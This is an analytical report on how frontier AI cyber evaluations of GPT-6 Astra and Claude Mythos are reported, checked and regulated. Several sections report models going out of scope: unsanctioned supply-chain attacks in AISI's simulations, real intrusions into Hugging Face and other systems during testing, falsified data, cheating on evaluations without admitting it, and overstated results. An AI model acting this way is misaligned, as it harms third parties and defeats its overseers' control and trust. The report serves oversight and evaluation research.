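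Most of what readers need to know about a test would not help an attacker. The number of attempts, the rules for success and the computing budget reveal nothing about an unpatched flaw. A reporting standard can require these details even when the exploits have to stay secret.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) is a standard for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. It sets out 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it because developers' reports often gave third parties too little information to judge the quality of a test. Developers can use the criteria as a checklist when they write a report, and outsiders can use them to grade it.

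*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the criteria to three reports from spring 2025. All three came out before the standard, so any gaps reflect ordinary practice at the time rather than a failure to comply. Developers may also have given the missing information to a safety institute in private. According to the paper, though, fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts find mistakes and suggest better methods.

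The first version of STREAM does not cover cyber evaluations. The earlier checklist for a single result includes much of what a cyber standard would need, but the standard would also need rules for evidence that the developer withholds. A developer could state how many findings it is withholding, who has checked them, how it chose the examples it published, and when it will release the rest.

By these measures, Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI about the flaws its models find. Its dashboard gives the number of withheld findings, lists the firms that check them and links to a policy with dates. OpenAI named an outside tester for Astra but did not say how many targets the model attempted in the expert-led tests, even though publishing that number would reveal nothing about the flaws.

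## Checking an assessment from outside

If a developer leaves out a number, or publishes one that an outsider doubts, the outsider has to get it another way. The options depend mostly on how much access the developer allows, and the table lists them from least access to most.

| What the outsider does | Example | Who sets access, time and model version | Who publishes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
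| Rereads the developer's evidence | Contractors who review Anthropic's bug reports | The developer | The developer, mostly as totals | The developer |
| Tests a model that anyone can download | AISI and its US counterpart on Kimi K3 | The testers | The testers | Taxpayers |
| Attacks the safeguards of an unreleased model | Four private firms on Astra | The developer | The developer | Not stated |
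| Runs its own tests of skill on an unreleased model | Irregular on Astra | The developer | Both | Not stated |
| Designs a new test around a particular worry | AISI on Astra | The developer, under a voluntary arrangement | Both | Taxpayers |

The developer also chooses most of the testers. In August 2026, OpenAI promised to work on Astra with government agencies and "select AI safety organizations", and to recommend security controls to them.

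Outsiders may learn almost nothing from a good result if the testing period was short. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had Astra for three days and could read its reasoning for two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. In 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model either way. AISI also ran short of time when it studied how easily Astra could evade monitoring, and did not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI's system card reports both limits, which a list of outside testers would not show.

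Unlike customers, the four private firms could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked a request. None found a bypass that met OpenAI's criteria. The criteria included how much forbidden behaviour a bypass unlocked and how much of the model's skill remained, so a bypass that worked for only a few requests might not have counted.

The tested version can also differ from the released one. When AISI reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest range, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI's point is fair when judging what customers can do with the model, but it does not weaken the finding about the model's skill.

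There is less public record of US government testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading US closed models. They didn't need its developer's permission to test it because the weights are public. AISI's list of posts also includes two joint pre-release tests with the US institute in late 2024, on OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No CAISI assessment of Mythos Preview or Astra appears to be public.

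### Irregular's results on Astra

Irregular's FrontierCyber test has 226 objectives on current software and hardware. Nobody has planted a flaw or prepared a route to any objective, so some may be impossible. Irregular grouped the objectives by how hard it expected them to be.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
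| Elite (7 objectives) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

The total supports OpenAI's claim of a large advance, and both models took the same version of the test. The difficulty labels are less useful, because Sol did slightly better on "hard" objectives than on "easy" ones, and Astra did better on "hard" than on "medium". Success on a "hard" objective is therefore weak evidence that the objective was difficult. The zeros on the seven "elite" objectives don't show much either. If those seven were a random sample of such objectives, seven failures would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 41%.

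Details in Irregular's own post change how serious the flaws in OpenAI's card appear. The card mentions zero-days affecting browsers and mobile phones. Irregular says it ran its browser test with the content sandbox turned off, so an attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary browser. The phone flaw it describes let an app with permission to read text messages alter or delete them, which is a real breach but far from control of the phone. The database flaw was more serious because it let an attacker who could reach the server run commands on it.

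The result that matters most for defended networks hardly changed. In Irregular's tests of evasion, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%, even though Astra was much better at breaking in. Each Astra success would cost roughly a third as much as a Sol success if both models had the same price per token.

Irregular thanks OpenAI in the post for its commitment to testing and doesn't state who paid for the work. Irregular found that Astra's attacks stopped short of fully hardened targets. OpenAI published that finding but still rated the model Critical, largely because of its own expert-led tests. Since the developer drew the more alarming conclusion, there is less reason than usual to suspect a friendly tester of playing down the danger.

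### AISI's results on Astra

AISI examined whether Astra would use a supply-chain attack against outsiders to pass a test, rather than how skilled it was at such attacks. A supply-chain attack harms a target by tampering with software that the target gets from someone else.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in 100 scenarios. A language model wrote the scenarios, using guidance about the situations most likely to prompt such attacks. In each one, Astra had to solve a difficult security challenge on a named network after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on. Other AI models simulated the computers and people, so nothing Astra did reached a real system. OpenAI's cyber filters were off, and AISI ran each scenario five times.

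OpenAI's card gives a result of 60 out of 499, or about 12%, while AISI's later report gives 29.2%, so the two appear to contradict each other. Both figures are shares of runs. The card's total is 499 because 100 scenarios were run five times each and one run was presumably lost.

| Astra's out-of-scope behaviour | OpenAI's card, 3 September | AISI's report, 28 September |
|---|---|---|
| Usual instructions, all scenarios | 60 of 499 runs (12%) | 29.2% of runs, or about 146 of 500 |
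| Usual instructions, ten selected scenarios | – | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Scope made more explicit, all scenarios | 2 of 500 (0.4%) | – |
| Scope made more explicit, the same ten | – | 4 of 49 (8%) |

AISI revised the test between the 12% and 29.2% results to make the simulation more realistic, and it may also have counted differently, so the rise does not show that Astra got worse. The 29.2% covers only runs that reached the last stage, an attempt to get malicious code into someone else's project. Some runs used up their budget before that point, so longer runs might have given a higher figure. The 8% and the 0.4% are not comparable either, because the ten scenarios were the ones where Astra had most often gone out of bounds in early testing.

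AISI chose the situations to provoke this behavior, so none of these percentages estimates how often Astra would do it for a customer. The comparison between models is more informative. Sol reached the last stage in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios.

Help Net Security's headline *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) fits only the few attacks that occurred after AISI made the scope explicit. The usual instructions listed the networks in scope, which did not include the public internet, but did not forbid using other networks. When AISI added a line forbidding this, the rate in the ten scenarios fell from 52% to 8%. Much of the behaviour therefore seems to depend on ambiguity, which is common in real instructions.

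In the ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs and always got the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that no person had written it. A defender of Astra could say that it asked and was told to proceed, whereas Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. But AISI's reply is a standard message in such tests, and a company that leaves an agent running overnight might well use something similar.

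Souly and colleagues name simulation awareness as the main limitation. Astra sometimes noticed errors in the simulated computers. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nobody could get hurt, the results would be much weaker evidence about real systems. AISI responds that in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly declared parts of the real world to be simulated and then acted on them. A model's belief that it is in a simulation therefore does little to protect the people it might attack. AISI still thinks this belief may have driven some of Astra's behaviour.

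OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round.

| Test | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: very hard tasks with a chance to go beyond the permitted target | 0% | 48% |
| OpenAI: 54,218 replayed coding tasks, share flagged for serious misbehaviour | 0.063% | 0.135% |
| AISI: simulated security tests with the internet apparently on | 29.2% | 6.3% |

The 48% comes from OpenAI's launch announcement; OpenAI has also published 56% for Sol on a test of this kind. The three rows are compatible. OpenAI built the first test after the Hugging Face break-in, and Astra may have learned to leave that sort of target alone without learning a general rule about staying in scope. The second test covers ordinary work, where both models rarely misbehave. Six days after release, OpenAI added to the card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and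 this is the right way to read its 0%.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the outside findings that undercut its picture of a better-behaved model. Socket is a security vendor with a stake in the subject, but the criticism is fair. OpenAI did publish AISI's result in the system card, which far fewer people read.

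### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bruce Schneier posted *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay he wrote with David Lie, on his blog, Schneier on Security. They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but had shown the public only a "highlight reel". Their main complaint was that Anthropic had not published the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output. Researchers testing similar models had found that a model that catches nearly every real flaw may also report convincing but nonexistent flaws in sound code.

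Schneier and Lie also questioned how new the ability was, because the security company AISLE had reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper, public models. When AISLE showed those models the relevant code, they identified the flaws in it.

The usual reply is that most of the effort lies in finding the right code to examine. Suppose ten of a program's 10,000 functions contain a flaw, and a small model recognises nine of them when given only those ten, a 90% success rate. If it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound functions, searching the whole program would produce about 500 false alarms along with the nine real flaws. Fewer than 2% of its reports would be genuine, so a maintainer would soon stop reading them.

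The reply is strong, but Anthropic's file ranking and error detectors also helped its search locate the flaw. A small model with similar support might do much better than in the example, as long as it could write the input that triggers the flaw. The two sides therefore disagree about how much of the search the surrounding software can do without a stronger model. To settle this, someone would have to give both kinds of model the same programs, tools and budget, mix in repaired copies of the code, and count false alarms as well as real finds.

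Later evidence partly resolves the complaint about false alarms. By May, outside reviewers had rejected about 9% of the serious findings they checked. Those findings had already been through Anthropic's own process, so the rejection rate for the raw output could be much higher.

AISLE's result also has little bearing on exploits. Recognising a flaw in a page of code is a much smaller task than building a working attack, where Mythos Preview had a large lead over earlier models. AISI, which does not sell models, also found Mythos Preview ahead on simulated intrusions. The sceptics have a stronger case about the model's ability to find flaws than about its ability to exploit them.

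Anthropic gains financially if customers and governments believe only its model can do this, and AISLE does if they believe a cheaper model is enough. Each also chose a framing that suits it, with Anthropic reporting the outcome of a whole search and AISLE testing the last step.

Schneier and Lie expected the model to be weaker on software unlike its training material, such as industrial controls or regional banking systems, unless an attacker supplied the expertise. The newer version's success on AISI's industrial range somewhat weakens that expectation for industrial equipment, but not for banks. Schneier and Lie also asked for independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and paid access for academic and civil-society researchers. Such access would help with a gap in the table of access levels, where every tester of an unreleased model is either a private organisation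 working with the developer or a government body.

### Misuse as a check

Real attacks can also show whether an assessment was right. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped in for a few decisions.

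If that account is accurate, it confirmed that models could carry out long parts of an intrusion almost unaided several months before AISI saw one complete a range. It also showed a weakness in most threat models, which leave out expert attackers. This group was already skilled and used the model to do more. A 2025 system card could have correctly rated a model below a human professional and still given no warning of this, because the attackers supplied the missing skill. The report also gave a reason to doubt the model's autonomy, because the model sometimes overstated its results, for instance by claiming to have login details that did not work. A program checks such claims on a range, but an attacker has to check them by hand.

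Security researchers criticised the report because it gave defenders little to verify. Such reports usually list technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Without them, outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for the attackers' identity and for the 80% to 90% figure. Anthropic also had an interest in appearing capable and vigilant. The account may be accurate, but it is weak support for Anthropic's assessments because only Anthropic could see the underlying records.

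A more recent attack provides even less evidence. In late November 2026, an attack that Engadget describes as AI-powered took some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions offline for days. When AISI published its December result, the government had not said who was responsible. Outsiders can't use the case to confirm or contradict anyone's test results until they know which model the attackers used and what it did.

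### When models under test reached real systems

The incidents of summer 2026 are better documented because the organisations running the tests had the logs. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during its own evaluations, after a mistake left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. In September, according to Help Net Security, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files.

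AISI also had an incident, which it discovered on 28 July when it noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, CyberScoop reports. AISI had been comparing two ranges in 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes AISI's count of 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

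Models went out of bounds in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%, but five of the seven models never did. Assuming AISI divided the runs evenly, each model had about 17, and Mythos 5 went out of bounds in roughly half of its runs. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* notes that neither Mythos 5 nor Sol was on sale in the configuration that AISI used.

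The incidents confirmed that these models can get into real organisations that nobody had prepared as targets, which the ranges could not show. They also confirmed a warning in Anthropic's April card that a more capable model does more harm on the rare occasions when it goes wrong. They don't show what a criminal customer could achieve, because the models often ran with filters off and large budgets.

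The incidents exposed how little earlier cyber assessments had covered propensity. A score on a security puzzle shows whether the model got the answer, but until that summer few assessments reported whether it had stayed within the rules. A week before its own incident, AISI had published a study of cheating in evaluations. Every model it tested had attempted to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit this when asked. The study treated cheating mainly as a threat to the accuracy of scores and the trustworthiness of agents. The incident showed that the same tendency could also harm third parties when the shortest route to an answer led outside the test.

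The incident also showed that outside evaluators make mistakes. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the models what they could and could not do with it, and AISI accepts that this may have been a cause. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the network. With the filters off as well, he thought the attacks were "entirely unsurprising". His criticism is reasonable, but it applies more to the set-up than to the finding, because many companies will accidentally give models unclear instructions and unrestricted internet access.

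AISI has since tightened its testing. It ran the December tests on its hardest range with the internet off, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The misconfigured router still gave the models an easier start, which AISI disclosed along with the results. AISI also wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, which it had spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt.

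## Explaining the results to regulators and the public

Outside testers see only what a developer agrees to show them. Regulators increasingly have the legal power to demand evidence, but they still have to understand it and explain it to people who don't read system cards.

### What developers must hand over

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show compliance. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that do not sign have to prove compliance in some other way.

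Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Their definition covers both uplift and autonomy, since it includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers as well as automating attacks. The developer must send the EU's AI Office a model report, which includes:

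- why the developer considers the risk acceptable, with what safety margin, and what would make that reasoning fail;
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards on and with the model at its full ability;
- all relevant test results, and how the developer elicited and scored them;
- at least five randomly chosen records from each relevant test;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for having used none.

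A report like this should fill several gaps in the public documents. For example, the number of targets that Astra attempted in OpenAI's expert-led tests seems to belong in it. The random records are useful because the developer can't pick the most flattering ones, but five is a small number. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts, five random records will include no success about 17% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more records.

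The code also gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests. Apollo Research had access to Astra for three days. OpenAI has not said whether it counts Apollo's work towards its duties under the code, but other testers with that little time would probably have to leave out a lot too.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless a national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risk. The developer may leave out of the summary anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The full report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can allow another 15 business days if it gets an interim version. Officials may therefore not see all the evidence until customers already have the model.

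The Commission could not enforce these duties when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but it could by the time OpenAI released Astra. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and lists independent external evaluations among the subjects of the requests.

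*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims such as test results. The criticism is fair, because even a complete model report is mostly the developer's account of its own work.

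In the US, individual states impose the duties. The table combines details from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
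| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus independent audits of compliance |

New York opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, much less than the EU's maximum.

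As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the New York law defines a "catastrophic risk" as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, whereas for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons it is enough that the model gives a person expert-level help. The definition therefore appears to exclude most cases in which a model helps human hackers. The attackers who used Claude Code in 2025 made a few of the decisions themselves, so their campaign might not qualify however much damage it did.

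Ransomware against small firms would almost never qualify either. Murray and colleagues assumed roughly $0.8 million per victim, so a single incident would have to hit about 1,250 firms to reach $1 billion.

Bot Mutiny reports that New York's public records law will not apply to the incident reports, so a bank could not request one to find out whether its supplier's model had caused an incident. The audits in Illinois may not help outsiders much more. An auditor can check whether a company followed its safety framework, but will have little to check if the framework doesn't define "severe".

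### Four translations of a test result

None of these laws settles how to explain a result to a minister or a newspaper reader. Assessors mostly use four kinds of shorthand.

| Shorthand | What a non-specialist learns | What they may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| A tier label, such as "Critical" | The developer thinks the model needs its strongest safeguards | An attack is likely soon, or other developers use the word in the same way |
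| "22 of 32 steps" | Roughly how far the model gets into a long attack | It succeeds 69% of the time, when it completed the attack in 30% of attempts |
| "$35 million stolen in simulation" | The model can exploit software that holds money | Thieves could take that much from a bank |
| "A time horizon of 16 minutes" | How demanding a task the model completes reliably | The model works for 16 minutes and then stops |

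A tier label is the easiest result to act on, because it comes with a list of safeguards, but it contains the least information. Step counts show gradual progress but are a poor measure of harm, since an intruder may already have stolen something valuable by step 20. Dollar figures are the most vivid and probably the most misleading, because readers have no reason to suspect that all the targets were small programs that thieves had already stolen from.

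### How AISI estimates a time horizon

The time horizon takes the most explaining. AISI defines it as the length of cyber task that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 80%. "Length" means how long a human expert would need, however quickly the model works. AISI estimates the horizon and its growth as follows:

1. It assigns a length to each task in a set of small, self-contained security problems. It timed human experts on over a third of them and relies on experts' estimates for the rest.
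2. It runs each model on the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. From the success rates, it estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.
4. It fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date, which gives the doubling time.

Suppose a model solves 95% of four-minute tasks, 80% of 16-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 19% of four-hour tasks. Its horizon is 16 minutes at 80% reliability and one hour at 50%. These success rates are invented, but AISI did estimate a 16-minute horizon at 80% reliability for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

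The same model can have very different time horizons at different reliability levels, so readers should check the reliability before comparing two figures. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus Research estimated horizons of about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Those estimates are for 50% reliability and are based on different tasks from Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute figure, so comparing them with it would greatly exaggerate the progress between the models.

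In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, first appeared. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 at the first rate and about 5.9 at the second.

AISI calls the revision an acceleration, though some of it may also reflect limited data. AISI fits its curve to only a few models and had even fewer for its earlier estimates, so a couple of strong new models can change the result substantially. Still, leaving out any one model only moves the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other evidence points to a similar pace. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from software tasks used by the research non-profit METR, and Lyptus found 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024.

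Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. The long tasks are too few and too short to measure how much better, since only six take eight hours or more and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit. An evaluator can only estimate a model's time horizon well if the model fails some of the longer tasks, so the upper limits for these two models are very uncertain. AISI says it is unclear whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

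The token limit also lowers the horizons. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. A minister who is reassured by "16 minutes" should know that the model would probably score higher with a larger token budget.

Help Net Security included the token limit when it reported the trend. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) was less careful. Its headline compares the trend to Moore's law, although AISI describes its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. The article also warns that access to these capabilities will spread over time, while AISI wrote only that it "may".

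### Four meanings of "critical"

OpenAI's label for its highest tier is confusing because security specialists and lawmakers already use the same word for other things.

| Phrase | What it describes | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Critical capability | A model | The highest level of cyber ability in OpenAI's framework |
| Critical vulnerability | One flaw in one program | The highest severity rating for a flaw |
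| Critical infrastructure | A service, such as electricity or payments | Society cannot do without it for long |
| Critical safety incident | An event | In New York's law, an incident the developer must report, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone |

None of these implies any of the others. Anthropic does not use a "Critical" tier for cyber, so Mythos Preview does not have one, but reviewers confirmed that some of the flaws it found were critical. A flaw rated critical may be in a program that no power station runs. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was serious enough to change how companies test models, but a break-in that injures nobody would not meet the loss-of-control example in New York's definition.

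CNA's headline about GPT-6 Cyber refers to a "'Critical' cybersecurity rating", which is easy to misread. Someone new to the subject could reasonably think that the product itself was badly secured. Even a reader who knows OpenAI's scale might assume that Microsoft's "Critical" is the same level, but Microsoft has its own definition.

A flaw's severity rating also depends on who gives it. The outside firms disagreed with many of Claude's "critical" ratings, so a different reviewer could reduce a reported thousand critical flaws to a few hundred, even if every flaw is real.

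The simplest solution is to avoid using "critical" on its own and instead write "OpenAI's highest cyber level", "a flaw with the top severity rating" or "the electricity grid". This takes a few more words, but readers do not have to work out which meaning the writer intended.

### What the financial authorities asked for

Much of the financial authorities' first response to Mythos Preview was private. The ECB prepared to question banks, and Anthropic promised to brief the Financial Stability Board. The Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA issued a joint statement to British firms on 15 May (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models*, 2026). By then, bank boards had had a little over five weeks to read Anthropic's and AISI's documents.

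The table compares some of the steps in the statement, which the FCA published on its website, with what a bank could learn from those April documents.

| What firms should do | What the April documents offered | What the bank still had to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure the board understands the risk | A readable account of AISI's tests | How the risk applies to its own business |
| Account for old, unsupported systems | Examples of flaws that had gone unnoticed for 16 to 27 years | Which old systems it still runs |
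| Fix more vulnerabilities, more quickly | A warning that thousands of reports were coming | How many would affect it, and when |
| Manage suppliers and open-source software | A few named projects, such as FFmpeg and FreeBSD | Which of its suppliers use them |
| Limit and contain attacks | Very little, because AISI's ranges had no defenders | Whether its own team would notice an intruder |
| Consider whether its insurance is suitable | Nothing | What its policy covers |

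The documents gave a bank good reasons to act but little help in deciding where to start. The most practical question was which of its systems were affected, and there was no public answer because nearly all the flaws were still unpatched. A longer system card could not have safely included this information, so confidential warnings to the affected suppliers probably mattered more.

AISI's April post does not establish the authorities' claim that current models already exceed a skilled practitioner, at higher speed and lower cost. It estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones but gives no success rate for people, so readers can't tell whether a skilled person would succeed more often than the model's 3 in 10. The claim about cost is more plausible, because the roughly $1,400 in computing estimated earlier for each completed attack is probably less than the price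 of 20 hours of a specialist's time.

Law firms and trade publications then changed the claim when they repeated it. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) reports that models "may already exceed" skilled practitioners. Digital Watch's *UK authorities issue guidance on frontier AI cyber risks in finance* mentions only "certain cyber-related tasks". Both versions depart from the statement's wording but match AISI's evidence more closely than the statement does.

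The authorities wrote that they did not intend their statement to introduce new expectations, but a *RegTech Analyst* headline called it "rules" ("Bank, FCA and Treasury set out AI resilience rules"). Baker McKenzie offers banks a more useful reading, which is that the statement creates no new requirements but signals how the FCA expects firms to apply the existing ones.

### How "3 of 10" changed in the retelling

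AISI reported the 3-in-10 result in one part of its April post and explained in the next that the network had no defenders. Anyone summarising the post could easily repeat the number and omit the explanation.

| Retelling | What happened to "3 of 10" | What happened to the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* | Kept | Kept the weak defences and the lack of monitoring, but "end-to-end" suggests that the model also broke in |
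| UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* | Became "a minority of attempts" | Kept that the network was fictional |
| Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* | Missing from the headline and opening, which report only that the model completed the attack | Kept "controlled environments" |
| The ESRB's paper on financial stability | Became a statement that the latest models can complete all the steps | Called the range an "official benchmark" |

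"A minority of attempts" is accurate but could mean one in ten or four in ten. The chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 41% at the lower rate and 92% at the higher. Computing's headline puts "unprecedented" in quotation marks, but the word does not appear in AISI's post.

Retellings could also make the result sound weaker. The journalist Tom Quinn reasonably opened with AISI's uncertainty about well-defended systems. But his article's subheading describes the model as struggling with "real‑world attack chains", although AISI had tested it only on simulated ones.

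The easiest condition to lose is that the model began with access to the network. "End-to-end" obscures this, as does AISI's own phrase "from start to finish". By contrast, AISI mentioned the weak defences in its main conclusion, which concerns "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", and The Decoder's headline kept them. This is only one example, but it suggests that a caveat is more likely to be repeated when it is in the same sentence as the finding.

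Some readers drew conclusions about a different ability. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, took the evaluation as support for Anthropic's claim that the model is exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities. AISI did observe the model finding and exploiting flaws by itself, but in prepared targets, which is much weaker evidence than finding new flaws in widely used software.

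Willison also cites Drew Breunig, who noticed that the model got further the more tokens AISI let it use. Breunig argues that if this holds for finding exploits, defenders will have to spend more tokens looking for flaws than attackers do. The worry is sensible, but AISI's result shows only that more tokens helped on a network where AISI had planted a complete attack route. In carefully maintained software, the search may eventually run out of flaws that matter, and a fix that one defender pays for protects everyone who installs it.

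*That Mythos moment*, an explanation for lay readers by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, overstates how consistent AISI's testing has been. It says that AISI has run the same tests since 2023 and could therefore compare models like for like. This is true only of the easier puzzles, where AISI's results go back to models from November 2022. AISI's chart for harder puzzles starts with models from August 2025, and AISI has kept building more difficult tests.

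AISI had only two cyberattack simulations, called ranges. When a newer version of the model solved both, The Decoder reported that it had cleared "all" of them.

### A paragraph for a bank supervisor

A supervisor who had to brief colleagues in April 2026 could have written:

> The UK's AI Security Institute told Claude Mythos Preview, a new AI model, to attack a practice company network with planted weaknesses and no defenders. Starting with access to the network, the model took full control in 3 of 10 attempts without human guidance. With only ten attempts, the true success rate on this network could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and a larger computing budget might raise it. The test shows that an intruder who reaches a poorly protected part of a network may need much less skill than before to take control of it. It does not show whether the model could break into a bank or get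 past a bank's security team. We should ask each bank which of its systems are unpatched or unmonitored, and how quickly it can detect and isolate an intruder.

The paragraph states the main conditions next to the finding, so someone who copies only the first two sentences still includes the conditions. It leaves out the 22 steps and the 73% on expert puzzles because readers could confuse those figures with the success rate. It also avoids the words "critical", "autonomous" and "end-to-end".

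The recommended questions make sense at 7% as well as at 65%. The paragraph would be too weak a basis for action justified only at the higher rate, such as ordering banks to disconnect a service. A supervisor would need a better test first. The paragraph also needed revising in May, when AISI reported six successes in ten for the newer version. Anyone who keeps such a briefing on file should record the model version and the date.

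A short headline can also include the most important condition, as in "AI model takes over undefended practice network in 3 of 10 tries."

### Marketing or early warning

Sceptics argue that documents like these exaggerate the danger because alarm is good for business. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checks this claim against the public evidence. Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as dangerous enough to justify an initiative worth over $100 million to secure important software, but GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks.

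This objection is stronger for some tests than for others. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones as often as the April version of Mythos Preview and came fairly close on ExploitGym, but it was far behind on ExploitBench. The sceptics are therefore right that Mythos Preview was not uniquely capable at simulated intrusions, but it had a large lead in building difficult browser exploits.

A rival that catches up quickly also makes the underlying warning more urgent. If only one company had such a model, restricting access would protect everyone for a while, but once several companies can build one, defenders have to prepare whatever Anthropic does. The sceptics' evidence counts against Anthropic's claim to be far ahead, but it doesn't reduce the risk to banks.

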